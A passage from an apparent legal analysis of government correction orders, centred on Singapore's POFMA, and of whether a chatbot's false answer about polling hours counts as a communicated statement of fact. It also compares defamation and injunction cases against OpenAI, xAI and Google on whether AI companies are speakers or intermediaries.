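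Under Singapore's Protection from Harassment Act, only a court can order a correction. The subject of a false statement can ask the court to make the author publish a correction, or to make an internet intermediary show one to its users. The court must find that the statement is probably false and that an order would be just and equitable. It can make some interim orders on preliminary evidence.

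The defence ministry sought an order under an earlier version of this Act after The Online Citizen published an inventor's allegations about a patent dispute. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled by two to one, with Chief Justice Menon dissenting, that the government was not a "person" who could apply. Parliament passed POFMA two years later, and ministers have since been able to order corrections without first persuading a judge.

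### Regulators

Singapore's newest system gives the decision to a Commissioner of Online Safety. Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act in November 2025, and most of it took effect on 29 June 2026. The Commissioner can send directions to the person who posted harmful material, whoever runs the group or page, and the platform, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026). These directions can require removal or restrict an account. The Commissioner can also give victims a right to reply (Reuters' *New Singapore law empowers commission to block harmful online content* (2025)), and the Act appears to allow orders to label material.

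The system does not yet cover falsehoods as such. The Act lists 13 kinds of harm, and the commission has started with five: harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. False material about a victim is among the eight still to come. Even once it is covered, the Act is meant for people whom a post harms, and a wrong closing time is not about anyone in particular.

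A regulator may also have close ties to the government. The first Commissioner, Francis Ng, came from the law ministry and had been a deputy chief prosecutor. That experience is relevant to harassment cases, but it would reassure few critics if the Commissioner had to rule on claims about a minister.

Australia's government proposed a bill in 2024 that would have left platforms, rather than the communications regulator, to decide which posts were false. The regulator could have demanded records from platforms, approved industry codes and set standards for handling misinformation, with fines of up to 5% of global turnover. Opponents argued that a company facing such fines would remove lawful posts to be safe, much as in India. They had also objected to a 2023 draft's exemption for content authorised by governments, which the 2024 bill dropped. The lower house passed the bill in early November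 2024, but the government abandoned it later that month because it could not get a majority in the Senate.

### The person affected

Many European countries have a much older form of correction in which nobody has to decide what is true. Under France's press law of 1881, anyone a newspaper names can send a reply, and a daily paper must print it free within three days. During an election period the limit falls to 24 hours, half the time a judge has under the 2018 procedure. In Germany a reply must keep to factual claims, but the publisher generally must print it without any finding that it is correct. The European Commission of Human Rights accepted this kind of rule in 1989, when a Spanish magazine objected to printing a reply it considered untrue.

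Readers then see two versions without a ruling on which is true, which works best when they have some way to judge between them. The right also needs someone to exercise it. If a report wrongly says that polls close at 6 p.m., it misleads voters but isn't about them, and they have no correct version to offer, though an election office does. The French law of 1881 also lets officials make a newspaper print a correction if it has misreported their official acts. This government correction power is much older than POFMA, but it covers only newspapers and periodicals, and only reports about what the official did.

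### Why the United States is different

A POFMA-style order would probably be unconstitutional in the United States in most cases, mainly because the rule against compelled speech generally bars the government from forcing people to publish a message they don't want to.

The leading case, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), concerned a right of reply. The newspaper had printed editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A Florida law entitled candidates to a free reply of equal prominence. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down. It reasoned that printing a forced reply takes space and money, so editors might avoid controversy. It added that the law would intrude on an editor's choice of what to print even if the reply cost nothing.

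The US Supreme Court struck down Florida's right-of-reply law, but Singapore's Court of Appeal reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Correction Directions, because the author can keep arguing for the original statement. The Miami Herald could also have left its editorials unchanged and disputed Tornillo's reply on the next page.

Later cases have extended this reasoning to online platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two disputes over state social media laws back to lower courts, but the majority relied on *Tornillo* to explain that a platform's choices about what appears in its main feed can be protected expression. A few months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as disinformation, although the law did not require them to call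 any particular statement false.

One exception, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, as long as this is not unduly burdensome. The closing time of a polling station is factual, but an answer to a voter's question isn't obviously advertising. In *Tornillo*, Justice Brennan noted that the ruling did not decide whether a state could require a retraction after a court had found a statement defamatory. A correction ordered by a judge after a finding of falsity might therefore have a better chance of being upheld than one ordered by an official.

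Elections also get some special treatment. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a ban would help against someone who deliberately spreads a false poll closing time, but much less against a chatbot's random error. An election office can still publish the right time itself, because the First Amendment limits only its power to make someone else do so.

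*Tornillo* protects editors' judgement, so how far it applies to chatbot answers also depends on whether those answers reflect anyone's editorial judgement. American courts have not settled that question.

### Does a fast correction need the executive?

The case for letting ministers decide is mainly about speed, and the case against it is mainly about self-interest. Put together, they form an argument with three premises:

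1. A correction has to be fast, so someone must be able to decide quickly that a statement is false.
2. The executive can decide faster than anyone else.
3. The executive is often the subject of the statement.

If all three are true, a system designed for speed will regularly let the government judge claims about itself.

Corrections during an election clearly need to be fast, since one that arrives after the polls close is useless. But a fast correction doesn't always require a fast finding that the original statement was false. France's 24-hour right of reply requires no such finding, with the drawback that it treats false replies the same as true ones.

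The evidence that the executive is fastest is weaker than it looks. Singapore's ministers have taken nearly a week on average to act. In the French case, the ruling came 16 days after the tweet, but the politicians took nine of those days to bring the case and the court took seven to decide it. A minister can clearly act within a day, and no French judge has yet done so under the 2018 law. But one case, which failed on several grounds, is little evidence of how quickly a judge on call could rule.

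Who can check a statement quickly also depends on what it claims. A minister can check a claim about what happened inside a prison sooner than others can, but anyone can look up when polls officially close, and a judge could confirm it in minutes. An election commission could confirm it even faster, and in some countries the commission is independent of ministers. Finding a chatbot's error would probably take longer than confirming it.

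The systems in this chapter strongly support the premise that the executive is often the subject of the disputed statement. India's unit was to check only claims about the central government, and Malaysia's first conviction was over criticism of the police. In France's one case, the executive was the author of the disputed statement, a minister's tweet. The argument overlooks this situation. Under POFMA, the minister's own colleagues would have held the power to order a correction.

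The argument is strongest for claims about how a government behaves, where officials know most and have the most to lose. It is much weaker for polling hours, because the correct answer is already public and a minister who misstated it would be easy to catch. But if officials close a polling station early and a chatbot accurately reports it, the published closing time is wrong, and the government has a reason to insist that it is right.

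## Whether a chatbot's answer is a communicated statement of fact

An election official can easily prove that a chatbot's answer is wrong if it gives 6 p.m. as the closing time for the polls. To use POFMA, a minister would also need the answer to be a statement of fact that someone communicated in Singapore. Parliament passed the Act more than three years before ChatGPT came out, and its definitions don't mention chatbots, but they are broad enough that an ordinary wrong answer would probably meet all of them.

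### Communication

The Act defines a "statement" as any word, number, image, sound, symbol or other representation, according to Singapore Statutes Online. This definition does not require a human author. Someone communicates a statement in Singapore by making it available, or causing it to be made available, to "one or more end-users in Singapore" through the internet.

A chatbot's answer to one voter in a private chat appears to count as communicated. The Act's first example of material is "a message", and its examples of internet intermediary services include messaging services, so Parliament evidently meant to cover more than public posts. Answers from a model that runs entirely on the user's own phone would be an exception, because they never travel over the internet.

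A company could instead argue that an answer read by one person falls outside the Act's purpose, which the Singapore Court of Appeal described in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v AG* (2021) as preventing the communication of falsehoods "among the general public in Singapore". But in the same judgment, the court treated a single user as enough for communication. A company that disputes communication after receiving a correction order must prove that it did not publish the material on the internet, or that nobody in Singapore could access it. That would be difficult once a voter in Singapore has read the answer. The judges were dealing with web articles and social media posts, so a later court could still treat private chats differently.

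An answer that the chatbot gave only once can therefore count. A minister can act on a statement that is no longer available, so it doesn't matter that the next voter reads 8 p.m. The bigger problem is proving what the chatbot said, because a voter's screenshot would be easy to fake and the company holds any logs that could settle the matter. An order may also be harder to justify over one mistake than over 4,000, although the minister makes that judgement.

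A direction must be issued to a person, and a chatbot is not a person. The Act makes it an offence to make a "bot", meaning a program for automated tasks, in order to communicate a falsehood "by means of the bot", which suggests that a person can communicate through software. But for the purposes of a Correction Direction, someone who merely provides an internet intermediary service does not communicate what passes through it. It is harder to say whether a chatbot company can rely on that exclusion.

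### Fact and falsity

A statement of fact is one that a reasonable person who perceives it would consider a representation of fact. "Polls close at 6 p.m." is plainly one, and so is "You have until six this evening". A voter who finishes work at half past six might instead read only that it will be too late to vote by then. A court that goes by the impression a text makes would probably find a factual claim in that answer too, because although it looks like advice, it makes sense only if the polls have closed by half past six.

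The test concerns how people read the text, so it doesn't matter that a language model has no beliefs or that its words came from random draws. Nobody at the chatbot company knew that the 4,000 wrong answers existed, which would make it hard to convict the company of knowingly spreading a falsehood. But that is no defence to a Correction Direction, which requires no fault and so doesn't depend on what the company knew or intended.

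One wrong detail is enough to make an answer false under the Act. For example, a reply that gives the right date and documents to bring but the wrong closing time is false.

### Harder cases

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to play a corrupt election officer, who announces that polls close at 6 p.m. No reasonable reader of that conversation would think the line was about a real election. But if the novelist stepped out of the story to ask when polls close tomorrow, and the chatbot still said 6 p.m., a reasonable reader could take that answer to be about a real election. If the novelist posted the officer's line online without the context, other people might take it as fact, but the novelist would be the one communicating it to them.

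Much the same applies when a user asks for a falsehood, such as a teacher who wants sample voting misinformation for a lesson. The teacher knows the text is false. The "reasonable person" in the Act isn't necessarily the teacher, though, and someone who saw only the text would believe it. But the Court of Appeal said to read material "in its proper context", which probably means reading the request along with the answer. In any case, a minister would have little reason to act before the text spread beyond the classroom.

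Hedged answers are harder to classify. "I think polls close at 6 p.m., but check with the elections department" still answers a factual question. "I think" makes the claim less confident, but it doesn't turn a closing time into a matter of opinion. A chatbot might instead say, "I couldn't find this year's hours. Polls closed at six last time, so it may be six again." This answer shows the reader that the chatbot is guessing and what the guess is based on. The sentence about the last election is still a statement of fact, which could be false. If it is true, a reasonable person might find no false statement of fact in the answer.

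The Online Citizen used a similar distinction after receiving a direction from the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, on 26 March 2026. *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (The Online Citizen, 2026) argues that the site's article drew inferences from parliamentary answers, legal frameworks and patterns of enforcement. The site published the required notices but did not accept that such inferences were false statements of fact. The distinction is more useful for claims about how officials behave, where people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, than for a closing time that anyone can look up.

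The Act's definitions don't mention predictions. "Polls will close at 6 p.m. tomorrow" is a statement of fact, even though it is about the future, because it reports an existing schedule. "You'll probably queue for an hour after work" is a forecast. A minister could order a correction to it only if it rested on a false claim about the present, such as that half the polling stations have shut.

An answer can also be true and still mislead the person who asked. For example, a voter might mention having a postal ballot to hand in and, a few messages later, ask when voting ends. The chatbot answers 8 p.m., which is right for polling stations, but postal ballots are due at 5 p.m. The Act covers statements that are misleading in the context in which they appear, and the voter's earlier message seems to be part of that context. If so, whether an answer is false could depend on the rest of the conversation,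 and an official would have to read it to decide.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known court ruling on whether a chatbot's answer states facts came in an American defamation case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of AmmoLand.com, was looking into a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. He already had a press release about it and a copy of the complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

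Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Riehl then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. After further attempts with the same link, it produced a summary saying that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, whom it described as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host, and the real lawsuit did not involve him and contained no such accusation.

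AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that when Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, long before the lawsuit began. Riehl had been sceptical from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output is not a publication. In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss it without giving detailed reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. On 19 May 2025 Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

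One ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing actual facts, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way. OpenAI's terms of use warned that output "may not always be accurate", and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and had no information from the relevant period. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's remark that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". Cason also found that Riehl had not believed the accusation, and held that the answer had no defamatory meaning for this reason too.

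Cason also ruled against Walters because he could not show fault. He had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent. Cason replied that this would make a company liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure on gun rights, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. No evidence suggested that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT would tell Riehl.

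The last ground was damages. Walters admitted suffering no harm, which defeated any presumption of harm. Walters could not get punitive damages either, because there was no actual malice and Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, a step Georgia law requires.

Showing that there was no fault or no damages would not help a company that received a Correction Direction, because POFMA requires neither. The Act is also easier to satisfy than English defamation law. Tedone (2026) points out in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that a claimant under English law must show serious harm to reputation and would struggle if the only reader didn't believe the statement.

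Only the ruling on meaning has a close counterpart in POFMA, and few voters are in Riehl's position. Riehl had the original document, sat on the foundation's board and received two warnings specific to his request. A voter who asks when polls close may have nothing to check the answer against. ChatGPT could not search the web when Riehl used it, but many chatbots now can, so a voter is less likely to be warned that the chatbot cannot access the information.

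The tests also differ. Cason asked what a reader in Riehl's position would think, while Singapore's Court of Appeal asks how an appreciable segment or a particular class of the potential audience would understand the material. It isn't clear how the Singapore test applies when each answer has only one reader. If a court took each answer separately, a company might defend an answer by showing that the voter who received it knew it was false. A few well-informed voters would make no difference if the court treated all 4,000 as the audience.

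### Whether a general warning is enough

Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. OpenAI argued in Walters that its warnings stopped readers from taking the output as fact. AEI compares this argument to the reasoning that protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell that nobody could have taken as fact.

But a parody gives readers a reason to disbelieve that particular text. A standing notice appears with every answer, correct or not, so it doesn't help a voter tell whether to doubt the closing time. If such a notice were enough, no chatbot answer, even a correct one, would be a statement of fact. Goldman makes a related point about defamation, that if disclaimers are enough to defeat these claims, there is nothing left to sue over.

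Many people use chatbots despite having reservations about them, according to the *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from IMDA, Singapore's media regulator. The guidelines cite a user who reportedly ended up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a company can't assume that users will check an answer before acting on it.

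A general warning helps even less under the Court of Appeal's test. Suppose the notice persuaded three in four of the 4,000 misinformed voters to check the time elsewhere. The other 1,000 would still believe that polls close at 6 p.m., and they could easily count as an appreciable segment. The judges thought a public disavowal might help an author, but it has to reject the specific meaning the minister identified, and "This chatbot can make mistakes" does not reject the claim that polls close at 6 p.m.

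A specific warning could work, such as "I have no information about this year's election, and the time below comes from an old web page." It gives the voter a reason to doubt that answer, much as ChatGPT's messages about the link and its cut-off date did for Riehl. The ruling in Walters is easier to defend based on those messages than on OpenAI's terms of use, although Cason relied on both.

Two lawyers from White & Case advise in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that "disclaimers alone are insufficient". Tedone expects Cason's assumption about reasonable users to become harder to sustain as people come to trust chatbots more. German courts have already rejected disclaimers as a defence. AEI, however, welcomes Cason's ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and trying to reduce errors. That argument is reasonable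 for damages, which can be ruinous, but it has less force against an order that only requires a correction.

Singapore itself encourages warnings. On 20 July 2026 IMDA introduced a voluntary standard "chatbot info card" on which companies can disclose a chatbot's limitations, along with its safety measures and complaint channels, according to MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). It would be strange if a company could exempt its chatbot's answers from the law on falsehoods by completing the card.

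### The government's position

Singapore's government takes the general view that its existing laws can deal with AI output. The MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether it had assessed those laws for serious harm that arises from the randomness of language models despite reasonable precautions, and whether it was considering strict liability (liability without fault). MDDI (2026) replied on 7 May that the Online Criminal Harms Act and "our misinformation laws" extend to harms that could result from the use of AI and its output. It added that courts could apply contract and tort law, and that it would keep studying possible gaps in accountability.

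MDDI did not name POFMA in its reply, though "our misinformation laws" almost certainly includes it. The statement could also be true without covering the polling-hours example. If someone uses a chatbot to write a false post and publishes it, the harm results from the use of AI, and POFMA clearly applies to the post. MDDI did not say that an answer in a private chat is a communication, or that the company behind the chatbot communicates it. Even if it had, its view would not bind a court.

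Ministers do not appear to have issued a direction to a chatbot's deployer over one of the chatbot's answers. The POFMA Office announces directions in press releases, and its *Media Centre* lists three Correction Directions in March 2026 alone, so an order to a large chatbot company would be hard to miss.

The nearest case is one of those three, the 23 March order to The Online Citizen's editor and publisher. The Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026) names heidoh.com as the other website that carried the article, and this seems to be the "AI-driven" media platform mentioned in Mothership's *Terry Xu & TOC publisher issued POFMA order over Attorney-General appointment article* (2026). But the order concerned a published article and went to the people who published it.

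When MPs have asked about other harmful AI content, the government has pointed to its work with platforms. In February 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that IMDA was "engaging X", the social network on which the images spread. A month later, it explained why ministers had issued no direction over the AI-generated videos about the prime minister. Neither case involved a chatbot misinforming the person who asked it a question, so they offer little guidance on whether ministers think POFMA covers such answers. Singapore's courts have not ruled on whether it does, because there has been no direction to appeal against.

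## Whether the company behind a chatbot is the speaker or an intermediary

A minister who wants to correct a chatbot's false answer has to decide whether the company communicated it or was only the intermediary. A Correction Direction applies if the company communicated the answer, and a Targeted Correction Direction applies if it was the intermediary. Section 11(5) of POFMA separates the two roles, and the Act defines an intermediary service as one that gives users access to material "originating from third parties". The company's role therefore depends largely on whether the words in the chatbot's answer came from someone else.

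A minister who misclassified the company as the speaker or as an intermediary could lose on appeal, but the company would normally have to comply in the meantime. The dispute over its role would almost certainly not be settled before the election.

The choice also affects who sees the correction. A Targeted Correction Direction suits a post that people keep finding, but few of the 4,000 misinformed voters would reopen an old chat, so most would miss the notice unless the company is a prescribed one that must also notify earlier readers. A General Correction Direction largely avoids this problem because the government can prescribe other kinds of recipient by regulation.

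Singapore has no ruling yet on whether the company behind a chatbot is the speaker or an intermediary, but German courts have dealt with similar questions in at least six cases since September 2025. There, anyone who unlawfully interferes with another person's rights can face an injunction, even if they were not at fault. A search engine that only links to a defamatory page usually has to act only after someone points out a clear violation. A company that adopts outside content as its own is directly responsible for it, and courts decide whether it has done so by considering how a reasonable average user would see the content.

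These injunctions order a company to stop making a claim rather than to publish a correction. But like correction orders, they don't require fault, so they are a better guide here than *Walters v. OpenAI*, where lack of fault was one reason the plaintiff lost.

### Grok's public posts

The easiest case is a chatbot that posts on a social network. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own account on X. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that in 2025 the account posted a false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, was funded with taxpayers' money. Campact found the claim because the exchange with Grok was publicly visible, according to *Campact v. XAI*, an overview of the case by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

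The Hamburg Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction against xAI on 23 September 2025. It held xAI responsible for Grok's statements on X because the company ran the account and had adopted the statements by presenting them there. *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the judges applied the ordinary rules for false statements in the media. Because the disputed claim was defamatory, xAI had to prove that it was true, and the company offered no evidence. The judges saw no sign that users of X would take Grok's posts less seriously because software had written them. The posts had also described Grok's statements as based on facts, which would give them more authority.

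A Singapore court would probably find this case simple too. The account's operator communicates the post, so it could receive a Correction Direction. The social network hosts the post and could receive a Targeted Correction Direction, as TikTok did over Chee Soon Juan's video. It shouldn't matter if the same corporate group runs both the account and the network. A user who tricks the bot into posting a falsehood might also be a communicator, for having caused it to be available.

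The Hamburg order is preliminary, so it doesn't finally settle the dispute. It is also a weak guide to how courts would treat private chats, because it concerned a public post, which the court could treat much like any other publication.

### Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google shows above the ordinary search results. LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich regional court dated 28 May 2026, concerned overviews that linked two related publishers to fraud. On 20 January someone searched for one publisher's name together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices. It then listed features of the alleged scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

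A repeated search on 26 January produced a differently worded overview with a new accusation that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed phone calls. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

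Google argued that this change had removed any risk of repetition. Munich Regional Court I accepted in its *Final Judgment* (2026, English translation) that the overviews vary and that the original ones no longer appear. But Google had not made a binding promise to stop, and nobody could reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. The court therefore granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. How far such an injunction covers reworded claims is a separate question.

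The judges treated the overviews as Google's own statements partly because the AI had evaluated the search results, rewritten them and arranged them under its own headings. More importantly, the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the claim that the publishers were connected to the dubious business. The judges added that only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms.

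Google relied on Germany's lenient treatment of search engines. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, doesn't expect search engines to check every page they list, because they have no contact with the authors and because people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Google's overviews, because Google could compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone, and people can find their way around the internet with ordinary links.

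An earlier ruling on autocomplete did not help Google either. In that case, the search engine had suggested words for a user's question, but an overview goes further by composing an answer.

Google also argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people remain responsible for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a headline that makes sense by itself, which a publisher is responsible for even if the article is more careful. Nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

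Google's last defence was the immunity that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosting services, which store material for other people. The court rejected it because Google had done more than host. If Google had won on these points, the publishers might have had no effective remedy, since they could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

This last argument is the most useful for POFMA. A Targeted Correction Direction depends on someone having communicated material through the intermediary's service, and if the AI invented the claim, no third party originated it. Other parts of the ruling apply less well to POFMA, which lists search engines as intermediaries whether or not the internet needs them and has no test for whether a company appears to have adopted someone else's words.

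The judges also left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, since the publishers had already complained twice. If a duty to check arises only after a complaint, Google's position is still somewhat like an intermediary's, even though the statement is its own. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the duty to check may matter more to search companies than whose statement it is. The court was unwilling to limit the duty to obvious violations, so a company might have to investigate any specific complaint.

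The ruling is not final. A Google spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the company planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) also reported the planned appeal in June, and no appeal court appears to have ruled since.

### Aachen extends the ruling to a chat service

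AI Mode, another part of Google's search service, lets users ask the AI questions and follow-up questions. It works much more like a chatbot than an overview does. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an injunction that the Aachen Regional Court issued on 24 September 2026 over AI Mode's answers.

A doctor had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital. When people searched for the doctor's name with the German word for being released from duties, Google's AI Mode described a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor complained to Google on 28 August, the day a colleague pointed out the answer. Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect.

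The Aachen judges followed Munich's reasoning that Google provided the AI search and was responsible for the answers it generated. They also thought Google could easily have checked this answer, writing that if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have concluded that the claims were false. This is a little optimistic, since the same kind of system had just mixed up two people, but a model often does better when told exactly what to check.

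The order came less than four weeks after the first complaint, which is fast for a court but too slow for a mistake about an election that is days away. Google's two refusals also counted against it, so the case doesn't show what the court would have done about errors that nobody had reported, as the 4,000 wrong answers about polling hours could be.

### Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamm

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of the same technology and refused an injunction against Google (LG Berlin II, 2026). A seller of branded perfumes had argued that Google was using its trademarks in AI Overviews and AI Mode. When users asked for "scent twins", or cheaper imitations, the answers named imitations of the company's perfumes and linked to their sellers.

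The judges reasoned that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user sees these answers as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the answers. In the judges' view, it only provided the technical means to present other people's content. The content of an answer depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the user's question.

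The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the answers and the legal questions differed. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that the Berlin answers largely stayed within the search results, while the Munich overviews added accusations and advice of their own. To win in Berlin, the perfume company had to show that Google was using the company's trademarks in Google's own commercial communication. A company can make a statement without using a trademark in this way, and the Berlin case did not involve a false accusation.

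The courts disagree about control. The Munich judges held that only Google could influence the algorithms, whereas the Berlin judges thought Google had no decisive influence on what an answer contained. Both are partly right, because a company chooses the model, the instructions and the search system, but not the sentence a particular user reads. Control over the system seems more relevant to a correction order, because someone has to be able to add the notice.

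In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court also denied relief, but for a different reason. Plastic surgeons had challenged an AI Overview about a medical procedure. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the judges found that the text was not false when read in full, but confirmed that Google could in principle be liable for incorrect overviews. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that this liability would arise under competition law, because a false AI answer might unfairly impede a business. The ruling therefore gives little support to the view that Google is only an intermediary.

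On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled on a clinic's chatbot under unfair-competition law, in a case closer to the situation of an ordinary deployer. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno groups this ruling with the Munich, Hamburg and Frankfurt decisions as part of a convergence towards holding companies responsible for their AI systems' output. "Convergence" is a little too strong, because Vetrugno's list doesn't include the Berlin ruling.

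The clinic probably didn't train its own model, so if it is still responsible for its chatbot's answers, a deployer can't avoid being treated as the speaker by blaming the developer. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could then issue its first ruling on AI-generated statements. A decision based on unfair-competition law might not settle cases about reputation, though, and neither kind of case directly concerns a voter who is given the wrong closing time for the polls.

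### India's test and the American dispute

India's government stated in 2026 that an AI service's safe harbour (its legal immunity for other people's content) depends on what the service does, not on whether it is called an AI service or a platform. This fits the Information Technology Act 2000, which describes an intermediary as someone who handles an electronic record on behalf of another person. One route to immunity under the Act requires that a service not start a transmission, choose its recipient, or select or modify its contents. A chatbot that writes an answer would have difficulty meeting that condition.

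Under a test based on function, a company could be an intermediary when its users share files with each other and a speaker when its model answers their questions. That seems more sensible than choosing one label for the whole business, but the company may not know its legal position until someone has examined a particular feature, or even a particular answer. The government's view would also not bind an Indian court.

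In the United States, the argument is about Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company therefore loses the protection if it helped to create the statement in the statute's sense.

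A company could argue that its model only processes other people's text in response to a user's request. One precedent, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), closely resembles the German cases. A man complained that a Google search preview had placed his name next to words about a child abuse case, which was unrelated to his own case but appeared next to it in the same document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because another source had supplied the text and Google's automated trimming did not make Google its author.

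But a chatbot usually does more than trim. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court held that a website loses protection for content if it materially contributes to what makes that content unlawful. If a source lists a time as 8 p.m. and the chatbot changes it to 6 p.m., the error comes entirely from the chatbot. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written content could go beyond selecting or digesting other people's material and so fall outside the protection. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. These comments carry some weight but are not binding law.

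American courts may have to address this issue in defamation cases against Google. PPC Land mentions two, one brought by the activist Robby Starbuck and the other by the solar company Wolf River Electric, which says Google's AI invented a lawsuit against it. A court could reasonably protect an accurate quotation but not an invented accusation. A misleading summary of accurate sources would be harder to judge.

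Showing that Section 230 does not protect a chatbot's answers would remove only one obstacle to correction orders. If an answer is the company's own speech, the company loses Section 230's protection but has a better claim to the First Amendment's protection against forced speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. A chatbot company would similarly find it awkward to claim that an answer is both its own protected speech and information from somebody else.

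### Where each view fails

The best argument for treating the company as the speaker is that there is no other candidate. If a chatbot gives a closing time that appears in no source, there is no outside author or website to correct. The company also runs the system and offers its answers to the public. Although it did not choose the error, an order that only requires a correction is a modest consequence.

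The argument fails when a user supplies the falsehood. Suppose a volunteer pastes in a leaflet that wrongly says polls close at 6 p.m. and asks the chatbot to translate it. The chatbot writes every word of the translation, but the false claim comes from the volunteer, so it would be odd to order the company to correct it. The same problem arises when a chatbot faithfully summarizes a false news story.

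Treating the company as an intermediary makes more sense in those cases. Grünecker argues that it also reflects how AI search works, since the answers depend on users' questions and outside sources. If companies were responsible for every generated sentence as if it were their own, they might restrict their services too much. This concern is serious for injunctions with large fines and weaker for correction orders, although a company that expected thousands of orders might stop answering questions about elections.

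Grünecker also cites as support an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not assume that AI providers wrote every output. But a code about transparency can leave authorship open without implying that providers are intermediaries. Grünecker accepts that the code doesn't support complete immunity.

The intermediary view fails most clearly when a chatbot answers from its training. POFMA's definition is about giving users access to third-party material, and a voter who reads "You have until six this evening" gets no access to any page in the training data. The exception would be a passage the model has memorised and reproduces word for word. A company might say that the answer originates from the millions of people who wrote the training text, but in that broad sense almost everything anyone says originates from other people.

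### The four services compared

Classifying each answer by where the false claim came from is more sensible than giving the company one role for every answer. POFMA's wording allows this because section 11(5) protects someone who *merely* provides an intermediary service. A social network is an intermediary for its users' posts but would be the communicator of a false statement on its own company page.

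| Service | Where the false claim comes from | Order that probably fits | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering from its training | The model | Correction Direction to the company | Whether a memorised passage is third-party material |
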